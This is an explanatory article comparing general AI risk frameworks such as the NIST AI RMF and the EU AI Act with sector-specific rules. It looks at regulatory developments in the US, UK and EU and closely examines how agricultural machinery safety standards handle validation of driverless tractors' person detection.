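# Sector-specific profiles versus general rules for governing AI risk

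## What is a general AI risk framework, and what is a sector profile?

An AI risk framework is a list of things an organisation should do to find, measure and reduce the harm its AI systems might cause. General rules, which lawyers often call horizontal, apply to AI in every sector, so the same duties cover software that drafts letters and software that steers a vehicle. Sector rules, called vertical, apply to one field, such as medical devices, banking or farm machinery, and may be laws, technical standards or guidance from a regulator. Governments and standards bodies have been writing both kinds at once, often for the same systems. For instance, a company that sells diagnostic software in Europe has to deal with both an AI law that covers all sectors and older medical device law. Whether sector rules make AI safer or split its governance into overlapping and incomplete pieces depends partly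 on how much each document specifies and whether it is binding.

The best-known general framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF. It comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and standards and has no power to regulate companies. Congress asked for it in a 2020 law, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts. In the *Executive Summary* (2023) NIST describes the framework as voluntary, non-sector-specific and "use-case agnostic", so nothing in it depends on what the AI is for. (NIST has written "super intelligence" for AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026, as on its page *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*; the older term stays in use here.)

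### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Its tables divide the functions into 19 categories and the categories into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes, in a sentence or two, something that should be true of the organisation or the system.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories | Example |
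|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and training | 6 | 19 | It keeps an inventory of its AI systems (Govern 1.6) |
| Map | Works out what a system is for and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 | It documents the limits of what the system knows (Map 2.2) |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 | It evaluates fairness and bias and records the results (Measure 2.11) |
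| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks | 4 | 13 | Someone has the job and the means of switching off a misbehaving system (Manage 2.4) |

Govern covers the whole organisation and continues alongside the other functions, which follow a rough order for each system. In Map, a team records the system's purpose, its users and the people it could harm. The team should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build it. In Measure, the team tests for the risks it has listed. In Manage, it uses the results to decide whether to reduce, transfer, accept or avoid each risk. NIST expects users to repeat these steps because both the system and its surroundings change after launch.

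NIST says explicitly that the AI RMF is not a checklist. An organisation may choose which subcategories to apply, so an outsider learns fairly little from a company's statement that it "uses the AI RMF". The subcategories also contain no numerical thresholds. For example, under Measure 2.6, which covers safety, a system's remaining risk should stay within the risk tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself under Map 1.5. Two makers of the same product could set tolerances that differ by a factor of a hundred and both follow the framework.

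NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) leaves evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work, including how to measure whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy. A comparison between general and sector rules therefore starts without a measured baseline for the general rules.

NIST is also revising version 1.0, according to a notice on its main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, but it had published no new version by the end of November 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That presumably affects Govern 3, a category on workforce diversity, but it does not affect the four functions or the items on validity and safety.

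### What a profile does

A profile adapts a general framework to one setting, sector or technology by selecting, interpreting or adding to its items. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes use-case profiles, which cover a specific application such as hiring or fair housing. Cross-sectoral profiles cover a technology or business process used in many fields, such as large language models, cloud services or procurement. NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 is cross-sectoral. A profile for critical infrastructure is at the concept stage, outlined in NIST's *Concept Note*.

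NIST also uses "profile" in a different sense. A temporal profile describes how an organisation or a whole industry manages AI risk today (the Current Profile) and how it would like to do so (the Target Profile). The organisation or industry then turns the gap between the two into a work plan with costs and priorities.

There is no template for any of these profiles. NIST presents that as flexibility, and it is, but it also makes profiles harder to compare. A hospital group and an insurer can each write a profile that shares no headings with the other's. Anyone comparing them then needs a crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another.

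Many sector documents are not profiles of the AI RMF. Machine safety committees were writing rules about automation, and bank supervisors about statistical models, long before 2023, and they have mostly extended those rules. NIST seems comfortable with this. In AI RMF 1.0, it advises that AI safety work take its cues from fields such as transportation and healthcare and align with their existing guidelines or standards, so on physical safety, at least, the general framework refers its users to sector rules.

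### One item in three fields

Measure 2.5 is a good test of how much a profile has to add. Under it, developers demonstrate that a system is "valid and reliable" and document how far its results generalise beyond the conditions in which they developed it. Roughly, a system is valid if it does its intended job and reliable if it keeps doing so.

NIST gives more detail in the Playbook, an online companion to the framework. For this item, the Playbook's *Measure* chapter suggests that teams define the operating conditions, check that a test measures the concept it claims to measure (construct validity), and check that results hold outside the training conditions (external validity). It also suggests that they monitor for use outside the system's limits and decide beforehand how to respond, for example with an alert or a human review. These suggestions are sensible, but they still apply to any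 AI. Suppose three teams try to put the item into practice, with invented but plausible figures.

For a driverless tractor, validity largely means stopping for people. The team first has to define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which an automated machine is designed to work safely, such as fenced fields, gentle slopes, daylight and no fog. A tractor moving at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres if it takes half a second to react, and another 1.5 metres if it then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It therefore has to detect a person, including a child half hidden by the crop, from more than 3 metres away. If the tractor detects a test dummy in all of *n* independent trials, the team can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To claim fewer than one miss in 10,000 with that confidence, the team needs about 30,000 trials without a miss.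 The result applies only to the conditions tested, so it covers dusk or dust only if the trials included them.

A diagnostic tool needs quite different evidence. The team compares its output with a trusted reference, such as a biopsy, and reports what percentage of sick patients it flags and what percentage of healthy ones it clears. If both figures are 90%, half of the flags are correct in a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has the disease. In general screening, where one person in a hundred has it, only about one flag in twelve from the same tool is correct. A validity claim for this tool is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population, and a healthcare profile would have to require developers to do so.

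A credit model is hard to test because data on defaults arrives late and is incomplete. A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have. The team has to define default (ninety days in arrears is a common choice) and then test ranking and calibration separately. Ranking is good if riskier applicants get worse scores. Calibration is good if, for example, about 2% of the loans given a 2% chance of default do default. A recession can raise the actual default rate on those loans to 5% without changing the ranking. The lender could then still use the model to choose between applicants, but not to set interest rates.

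The general item helps somewhat in all these cases because teams might otherwise skip the question. But somebody who knows the field has to choose the quantity to measure, the test conditions and the pass mark. A sector document that only restated Measure 2.5 for tractors would add paperwork without improving safety.

### Who has to follow what

Documents that look alike can differ completely in legal force. A company that breaks a binding law, such as the EU's AI Act, faces fines and may have to take its product off the market. But legislators who write for all sectors tend to use broad terms. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and, like Measure 2.5, sets no number.

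In the EU, harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard. Once the Commission cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. A maker may ignore the standard but must then show by other means that its product meets the law, which is usually slower and less certain. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though private bodies write it. An amending law of July 2026, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also obliges the Commission to request standards that help makers comply with the AI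 Act and the sector product laws together.

A voluntary consensus standard without that citation has no legal effect. Companies follow it because customers or insurers expect them to, or because a court might later treat following it as a sign of ordinary care. The AI RMF has about the same force, although an agency published it. Such texts can gain legal weight when a legislature refers to them. Texas did this in a 2025 law, which gives companies a defence in some cases if they substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile.

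Supervisory guidance is harder to classify. A regulator uses it to explain to the firms it supervises, or to its own inspectors, how it understands good practice under existing rules. US banking agencies have stated in regulations that such guidance lacks the force of law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, uses nonbinding language in its AI framework for bank examiners. The framework says controls "could" grow stricter as the possible consequences grow, describes its risk tiers as illustrative, and does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI. A bank can lawfully depart from the framework, but it should expect to explain why, because the examiners who read the framework also inspect the bank.

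### How a committee makes a standard

A consensus standard is a technical document agreed on by a committee of interested parties under rules that require the committee to address objections. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, the process starts with a proposal and a vote on whether the work is worth doing. The national bodies nominate experts, often from companies in the field, who form a working group and write a draft. Committee members send comments, which the group must address as it revises the draft. A later draft goes to all the national bodies for a vote. It passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process commonly takes about three years, and ISO reviews the published standard at least every five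 years.

Consensus in this sense is weaker than unanimity. ISO requires only that no important interest group maintains its opposition on a substantive issue, so a committee can overrule a lone objector after seriously trying to resolve the objection. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC work in much the same way, with larger countries' votes carrying more weight. Groups that never send anyone to the committee raise no objections there.

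Machinery safety standards are arranged in three levels, from general to specific. Type-A standards apply to all machines. The main one, ISO 12100, sets out how designers should identify hazards and reduce risk. Type-B standards each cover one aspect of safety, such as noise or safe distances, or one kind of protective device, such as guards or two-hand controls. Type-C standards each give detailed requirements for one class of machine, such as industrial robots. Where a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B standard, it takes precedence for the machines it covers.

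NIST's AI RMF resembles a type-A standard, a cross-sectoral profile resembles a type-B standard, and a use-case profile resembles a type-C standard. Unlike those standards, NIST's scheme has no rule of precedence, so a company facing two conflicting profiles has to resolve the conflict itself.

### The high-risk category of the EU AI Act

Most of the heavier duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk systems. These duties cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. Annex I lists older EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass a conformity assessment (a check before sale that it meets the rules) by an outside body. For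 products in Section A of Annex I, the Act's requirements apply together with the product law, and the maker goes through one assessment procedure for both. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026) gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and any detailed AI requirements have to come through the sector's own law. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

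This scheme treats the tractor, the diagnostic tool and the credit model differently. It covers the diagnostic tool through Section A if device law requires an outside assessment. It covers the credit model through Annex III, which includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness. The leasing industry's federation points out in *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* that Annex III does not include AI that detects financial fraud. The driverless tractor is now outside the main rules, because the law on agricultural vehicles was in Section B from the start and the EU took machinery out of the main rules in July 2026. The scheme is therefore general only in a loose sense, since it covers the credit model through its own list, the diagnostic tool jointly with a sector law, and the tractor hardly at all.

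## Why might sector rules improve safety, and why might they fragment it?

By early 2023 governments had split over the two approaches. Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023) compares the EU, which was then negotiating one law for nearly all uses of AI, with China, which was writing separate rules for particular kinds of algorithm. China's method let its regulators target their requirements more precisely. But even China, the leading example of separate rules, had a general component. Its officials gathered information on algorithms, such as training data sources and security risks, in a central registry that could support all the rules. Hardly anyone now defends a pure version of either approach, and the disagreement is mostly about which kind of rule to rely on more.

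### The case for sector rules

A regulator that has dealt with one field for decades knows how people get hurt in it. Machinery inspectors know that operators climb in to clear a blockage without switching the machine off, and hospital regulators know that nurses stop responding to an alarm that goes off too often. A sector rule can name such hazards and require tests for them. Under a general rule, the developer has to find the hazards itself, and a software company new to farming may well not realize that operators clear blockages while the machine is on.

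Sector rules can also set testable thresholds. No single accuracy figure would work for everything the AI Act covers. Under a 99% requirement, a vehicle that meets people in its path 500 times a year could fail to detect five of them and still comply, while a tool that suggests tags for an image library could fail over errors that don't matter. A single rule on explanations would have the same problem. A doctor can read an explanation of a model's output before acting on it, but an automated vehicle has to brake within a fraction of a second, so an explanation may help investigators afterwards but can't prevent the collision. If legislators put both systems in one high-risk category, they have to either write the duty loosely or impose on every field requirements that only some need.

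Sector rules can also be easier to enforce, because existing regulators already have powers and expertise. A medical device authority can order a recall, and bank examiners already inspect banks. A new AI regulator would have to compete with existing agencies for staff who understand medicine, lending and machinery. The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and instead rely on existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards.

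All of this depends on the field having a regulator with enough staff and past experience of the hazard. It looks doubtful that regulators have enough staff in Britain, where at least 13 have remits relating to AI and none deals only with AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that regulators warned a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that legal powers alone would not be enough and that they needed more money and closer cooperation. Experience helps least with new kinds of failure, and a regulator close to its industry may see risks the way the industry does.

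### The case for general rules

Some AI failures have little to do with the sector. A model trained on data that underrepresents a group tends to work worse for that group, whether it reads scans or job applications. Rough's House of Commons Library briefing, *AI safety* (2026), gives the example of diagnostic tools that are less effective for minority ethnic patients. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) extends the point to hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening. These uses raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, which gives regulators a coherent basis for common rules. The paper is much more sceptical about rules for general-purpose AI, which it considers broad but shallow. If every sector regulator has to discover the problem of underrepresentative data separately, some will do so years after others.

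Tenant screening also illustrates the coverage argument. Regulators routinely inspect banks and hospitals, but not most landlords. A general law covers landlords' software without anyone first having to decide that the rental sector needs AI rules. Lord Holmes, in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, argues along these lines for a single bill covering the whole British economy, grounded in human rights and common principles.

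Rights are perhaps the hardest thing for sector safety rules to cover, because product safety law is mainly about injury and damage. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes harms reported to the committee, including cameras that recognise faces in public places without people's consent and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Neither injures anyone in the product safety sense, so a machinery inspector would have no reason to object to them. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risk. A hospital regulator can put duties on the hospital, but it may have no authority over the company that trained the model.

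Common rules could also make evidence easier to compare. If a hospital regulator counts adverse events and a bank supervisor counts model errors, nobody can say which field handles AI better. A general framework can at least require the same basic record of what failed, how often and for whom.

The last argument is that separate sector regimes make companies pay for the same compliance work more than once. Suppose a company sells the same camera system for tractors, warehouses and hospitals. Let *C* be the cost of compliance work common to all its markets, *S* the cost of work specific to each market, and *n* the number of markets. Entirely separate regimes cost the company *n*(*C* + *S*). A shared base with sector additions costs *C* + *nS*, which saves (*n* − 1)*C*. With three markets, €200,000 of common work and €100,000 of specific work per market, the shared base reduces the total from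 €900,000 to €500,000.

That saving depends on *n* and *C*. A firm that makes only tractors saves nothing, since *n* is 1. Where most of the work consists of physical tests under field conditions, *C* is small and so is the saving. Each sector's authority also has to accept the common file. A general law can require this, but inspectors may resist it in practice.

### The American compromise and what followed

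The US government briefly had an official position between sector-specific and general rules. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, published a report on AI accountability. NTIA wanted sector regulators to keep responsibility for their own fields. It also wanted the federal government to build capacity that no single sector would provide, including national registers of high-risk AI systems and of incidents.

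NTIA expected common standards to be both necessary and difficult. According to *NTIA Publishes AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), NTIA thought that certain kinds of audit might be impossible to define without international technical standards. Under-developed standards would leave companies uncertain and make audits less useful. But sectors differ in their applications, risks and even vocabulary, a problem that participants in an ANSI session on healthcare and finance had also raised. NTIA's division of labour seems sensible only if somebody funds the shared part, which NTIA had no power to do.

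Federal policy has since kept the sector half of that compromise and dropped most of the rest. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes a system with no comprehensive federal AI statute, in which NIST offers a voluntary framework, sector agencies use powers from older laws, and state laws supply many of the binding rules. The White House framework of March 2026 would continue in that direction, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that it is not binding.

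State laws cover some areas that fall between federal sector regulators, so if Congress overrides those laws without replacing them, it would open gaps. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that by September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, though perhaps not quickly.

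### Britain and the European Union in 2026

Britain has no general law written for AI and relies on existing laws on data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, as Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) explains. Ministers call this sector-based oversight, and EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) lists the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office among the enforcers. The label is a little misleading because the Information Commissioner enforces data protection law in every sector, which gives Britain general rules that cover AI.

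Parliament has become less happy with this arrangement. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee still thought the sectoral approach was right, according to Wired-Gov, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved inadequate. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. The government had not introduced such a law by October 2026, according to Rough, or used the powers to regulate AI safety it gained in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

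Two committees have since asked for more, for different reasons. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the law "patchy and confused" and wants a dedicated AI Bill and a single regulator. It also complains that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the dangerous ones. Medical devices are a partial exception because they need an assessment before sale. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is mainly about the most advanced models and identifies ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment. That committee doesn't think one general law would be enough and suggests combining targeted rules, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

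The government has sent mixed signals. In September a spokesperson told Business Quarter that ministers should not assume the existing framework would always be enough. In December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent checks before release as "counter-productive". *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he also said dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. His main worry is that Britain could lose access to American systems if its rules were stricter. That argument applies to strict rules of any kind, so it is no reason to think sector regulators would do better than a general one.

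The EU has the kind of general law that the human rights committee wants for Britain, but only parts of it apply so far. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, which matter most for a comparison with sector rules, have not taken effect yet.

Even once they do, the EU will depend heavily on sector bodies. Member states can assign enforcement of the Act to the authorities that already supervise medical devices or other products, and for many products they probably will. The Act sets up a European AI Board to coordinate between countries, but within each country Article 74 only requires governments to help the authorities coordinate, without specifying an institution to do it. A device inspector and a labour inspector could therefore apply different ideas of "appropriate" accuracy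 under the same article.

### Gaps, duplication and conflict

Critics of sector rules often complain of fragmentation, but the word covers problems with quite different consequences.

A gap is a risk that no effective rule covers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found an example in environmental harm. Seven provisions across Taiwan, India, Kenya, the UK and Brazil list it as a risk of AI, but none of the twenty jurisdictions has legislated an environmental obligation specific to AI. Ordinary environmental law may still limit a data centre's emissions, so the gap could be smaller than this finding suggests.

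Duplication occurs when two sets of rules require much the same work. For example, EU data protection law gives people some right to an explanation of automated decisions about them, and the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems. A lender that rejects a loan application may have to prepare for both and get separate legal advice on how detailed each explanation must be.

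Two rules conflict when following one makes it harder or impossible to follow the other. A US lender that wants to test its model for bias under NIST's Measure 2.11 would like to know applicants' ethnicity. Regulation B, a federal credit rule, generally forbids lenders from asking, with exceptions for mortgages and some other cases. Many lenders therefore estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses. Regulation B takes precedence because it is binding and NIST's framework is voluntary, but the lender ends up with a less accurate test.

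Duplicate reviews cost money but don't necessarily increase danger. If two independent reviewers each catch 80% of dangerous faults, together they catch 96%, so the second review improves safety. If the second reviewer only rereads the first one's report, they still catch about 80% together, and the company has wasted its money on the second review. In a gap between sector rules, nobody looks for faults, so they go undetected until someone gets hurt or happens to notice them.

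Duplication can reduce safety indirectly. A small firm with two safety engineers may lose months of testing to a second set of forms. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (2026), a systematic literature review, lists fragmented regulation and obstacles to innovation at small firms among its main findings. This is some evidence of a burden, but it does not show that firms cut their testing or that such cuts led to harm.

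Governments that try to remove duplication between rules may instead create gaps, because two rules with similar headings can cover different hazards. Legislators can tell whether one is redundant only by comparing the two requirement by requirement.

### What would count as evidence

Claims that one approach is "safer" can rest on the text of documents, on what organisations do, or on what happens to people and their money. A finding about one of these doesn't establish anything about the next.

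| Level | What would favour sector rules | What would favour general rules |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Sector texts contain hazards, tests and pass marks that general texts lack | Sector texts mostly repeat general ones, or leave out whole fields and kinds of harm |
| Conduct | Firms run tests, change designs or delay launches because of a sector rule | Firms fix common failures in fields that had no AI rules, or sector paperwork displaces testing |
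| Outcomes | Injuries, errors or losses fall more under sector rules than in similar uses under general rules alone | Harm falls across many fields after a general law, including those without a sector regulator |

Documents are the easiest to study, and most of the available research covers only them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* counted 101 instruments in its twenty jurisdictions. Of these, 25 govern a single sector, and they contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Sector instruments average 3.9 provisions and the others 3.8, so by this crude measure they are about equally extensive. Ten of the jurisdictions have no sector instruments at all. The count shows that sector rules are a major route for governing AI, but it gives a provision that sets a braking distance the same weight as one that calls for "responsible use".

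Researchers need access to test records, inspection reports or staff to learn how companies behave. Policy documents are not enough, because a company can adopt a policy and ignore it. Ideally, a researcher would find a test that firms began to run only after a rule required it, then check whether they changed products that failed.

Outcomes matter most but are the hardest to measure, partly because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a type of machine causes two serious injuries per million hours of operation and a new rule halves that rate. Researchers would need about 24 million hours of operation before the rule and another 24 million after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to separate the rule's effect from ordinary improvements in the technology. If the rule makes reporting compulsory, recorded injuries may rise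 even as actual injuries fall.

Neither Britain nor the EU has much of this evidence yet. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of the ten gaps it identifies, and this gap leaves British regulators without a reliable count of AI failures. In the EU, researchers cannot measure how the high-risk duties affect accident rates until companies have to follow them.

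## What do agricultural machinery standards add to general safety rules?

The safety standards for farm machines grew out of risk assessments that engineers were doing long before machines had AI. ISO 12100 applies to every machine. IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems in any industry, and ISO 25119 adapts its approach to the control systems of tractors and other farm machines. ISO 18497, the newest and narrowest, covers farm machines that do some or all of their work without an operator. The requirements mostly become more exact at each step, but ISO 18497 doesn't specify how reliably a driverless tractor has to detect a person, which is the most important figure for such a machine.

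### From all machines to farm machines

A designer who follows ISO 12100 starts by setting the machine's limits: who will use it, where, for what, and how they might misuse it. The designer then lists the hazards and estimates each risk from the severity and probability of the possible harm. If a risk is too high, the designer has to try remedies in a fixed order. Safer design comes first, such as a lower top speed, followed by guards and other protective devices. Warnings and instructions come last because they work only if people read and remember them. The same method applies to a bread slicer and a combine harvester, and it doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk for either.

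Many protective devices now depend on electronics, which can fail. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 means fewer than one per 100 million hours. Higher levels also require stricter software development and usually some redundancy, so that one broken part can't disable the function.

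Several industries have written their own versions of IEC 61508. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and IEC 61511 covers chemical plants and similar processes. ISO 25119 covers farm machines, including tractors, self-propelled ride-on machines and the equipment they pull. It can also be used for street sweepers (ISO, 2018).

ISO 25119 uses five agricultural performance levels (AgPLs) instead of SILs, from a (the lowest) to e (Promwad, *ISO 25119 & Software Development for Functional Safety of Agricultural Machinery*). The standard does not assign levels to individual functions. Type-C standards for particular machines do that or, where they set no level, the manufacturer does (ISO, 2019). A tractor manufacturer therefore gets more help than a user of NIST's framework, who has to set a risk tolerance without a prescribed method, but the manufacturer still has to make the important judgements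 itself.

For a long time there was nothing more specific for driverless machines. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard robot that weighed 1.9 tonnes loaded and could travel at 3 metres per second. Its developers reviewed the safety systems of driverless factory vehicles and concluded that these could not handle the variability of an orchard, so they used ISO 13849-1 instead, a general standard for the safety-related controls of machines. In this case, the general standard gave the developers a usable method, but they had to supply all the knowledge of orchards themselves.

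### What ISO 18497 covers and leaves out

ISO published ISO 18497 in 2018 as a single document on "highly automated" farm machines. In July 2024, ISO replaced it with the four parts of *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024).

| Part | Subject | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine design and vocabulary | Start-up, operating modes, lights and sounds, monitoring, response to faults |
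| 2 | Obstacle protective systems | How to design the systems that protect people and objects in the machine's way |
| 3 | Autonomous operating zones | How to design the areas in which machines work without an operator |
| 4 | Verification and validation | How to check that a machine meets its requirements and is safe in its intended use |

Some of this is more detailed than anything in a general AI framework. Part 1, for example, has clauses on the alarms a machine needs when nobody is driving it. KAN's *Highly automated agricultural vehicles* describes a precaution from German occupational safety practice (KAN is a German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standards work). Once somebody enters a safeguarded area, machine parts may move only one at a time, slowly and under manual control. Automatic work can resume only after everyone has left, the access points are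 closed and somebody outside has confirmed this by hand.

ISO 18497 also describes the automation of each function of a machine separately. Carmakers usually rate a whole vehicle on the six levels of SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. ISO avoided those levels because farm machines vary and do several jobs at once. For example, a harvester may steer itself while an operator controls the height of the cutter.

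ISO 18497 does not apply to forestry or to operations on public roads, so it does not cover a self-driving tractor while it travels along a public lane between two fields. The standard also excludes machines made before its publication and, it seems, self-driving kits on tractors already in use by then. *Safety of Automated Agricultural Machineries*, a systematic literature review, criticises ISO 18497 for applying only to field operations and overlooking others, such as repairs. The scope of the 2024 edition mentions hazards during service, so the criticism may apply less to that edition.

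The series sets out principles but no minimum rate for detecting people. Its scope statement excludes "additional detailed requirements" for design, verification and validation. ISO's reason is that nobody could accurately specify protective measures for every combination of machine and automated function. It classifies the series as type-B and expects committees to write more specific type-C standards later.

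Part 4 comes closest to setting a test that a machine could fail. Its main clause is about four pages long and is followed by about 30 pages of annexes on the physical properties of people and objects, environmental influences, test objects and example test procedures. These annexes are "informative", ISO's term for guidance, so a maker can follow the standard without running any of the example tests.

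The series hardly addresses machine learning. Part 1 defines a process as automatic when machine functions "follow defined rules", and a note adds that such functions can include artificial intelligence. That wording fits a controller that keeps a plough at a set depth, but it fits a neural network badly, because developers train the network on examples and nobody writes down the rule it uses to tell a person from a fence post. No heading in part 1 or part 4 concerns training data, or what a maker must check after retraining a model already in use. NIST's general framework is more specific than the farm standard on these points, since Measure 2.5 at least covers how far results generalise.

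### A person in the crop

The driverless tractor from the earlier example travels at 3 metres per second and needs 3 metres to stop. A worker, half hidden by leaves, is kneeling in its path to repair an irrigation pipe.

Under ISO 12100, the designers first try to make the machine itself less hazardous. If they halve the tractor's speed and keep the same brakes and half-second reaction time, it stops in about 1.1 metres. They could also make it lighter. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes driverless vineyard robots that weigh about 400 kilograms, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor with a spray rig. But many farm jobs need a heavy machine, so the designers of this tractor have to rely on a protective system that detects the worker and brakes.

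The next step is to decide how dependable that system must be. ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2018), the second part of ISO 25119, calls this step hazard analysis and risk assessment. The designers rate the situation on three scales:

- Severity is how badly the worker could be hurt. A tractor of several tonnes can kill, so they choose the highest class.
- Exposure is how often people are in the hazardous situation. If a picking crew shares the field on most working days, this is also in the highest class.
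- Controllability is how likely it is that somebody can still prevent the harm. In an ordinary tractor the driver might brake. Here there is no driver, and a kneeling worker may not hear the tractor or get up in time, so they choose the worst class again.

If the rating is the worst on all three scales, the required level is e. The designers then build the system to that level, for instance by running two independent channels to the brakes and using electronics that continually test themselves.

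Exposure is the easiest of the three ratings to dispute. If the farmer fences the field and keeps the crew out, exposure falls and so does the required level. The lower rating may reflect a real improvement in safety, or it may rest on an optimistic guess about how often people climb over the fence. *Risk Assessment Methods for Autonomous Agricultural Machines* points out that methods like this one estimate probabilities from past incidents, and that these data do not yet exist for autonomous farm machines. Without them, a maker can underestimate exposure and build a cheaper machine, and nobody can prove the estimate wrong.

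After that, the designers set the tractor's permitted conditions (its ODD), perhaps daylight, visibility above 50 metres, and fields with gentle slopes and short crops. The tractor has to recognise when it is leaving these conditions and stop. Finally, the designers validate the whole machine by recording how often it fails to stop for dummies placed in front of it. The dummies wear different clothing and stand, kneel and lie half hidden, with dust in the air and a low sun.

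### Where learned perception does not fit

Level e covers failures such as a broken cable or a crashed program. A learned detector can miss the kneeling worker even when every component works and the software runs as designed. Redundancy, the usual remedy, may not help, because two copies of the same model tend to miss the same person.

ISO 25119's letter rating does not require designers to calculate how often a working detector will miss a person. In ISO 13849, the factory standard that also uses levels a to e, level e means fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. If somebody is in the tractor's path once every 100 hours and the detector misses one person in 10,000, it will miss a person about once per million hours. That is ten times the limit for the electronics, even if nothing ever breaks. To get down to one miss per 10 million hours, the detector could miss no more than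 one person in 100,000. Designers would need about 300,000 trials without a miss to show that with 95% confidence.

In an early paper on this problem, *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures*, Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft (2016) used a standard for personal care robots and also arrived at safety level e for collision avoidance by a field robot. They proposed applying the safety level to checks that the camera and its software are working, and using ISO 18497, then a draft, to quantify how well the machine has to detect things.

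They tried the first half on a stereo camera of a kind used on farm machines. One check required the image to use more than a tenth of the available grey tones. Another required a white board with a black cross to produce more than 900 points in the right place in the camera's three-dimensional reconstruction. The checks caught a covered lens but missed partly covered ones. Even perfect checks of this kind would show only that the camera works properly, not that the software would recognise a kneeling worker. The proposal relied on ISO 18497 to supply detection figures for that, but the 2024 edition does not include them.

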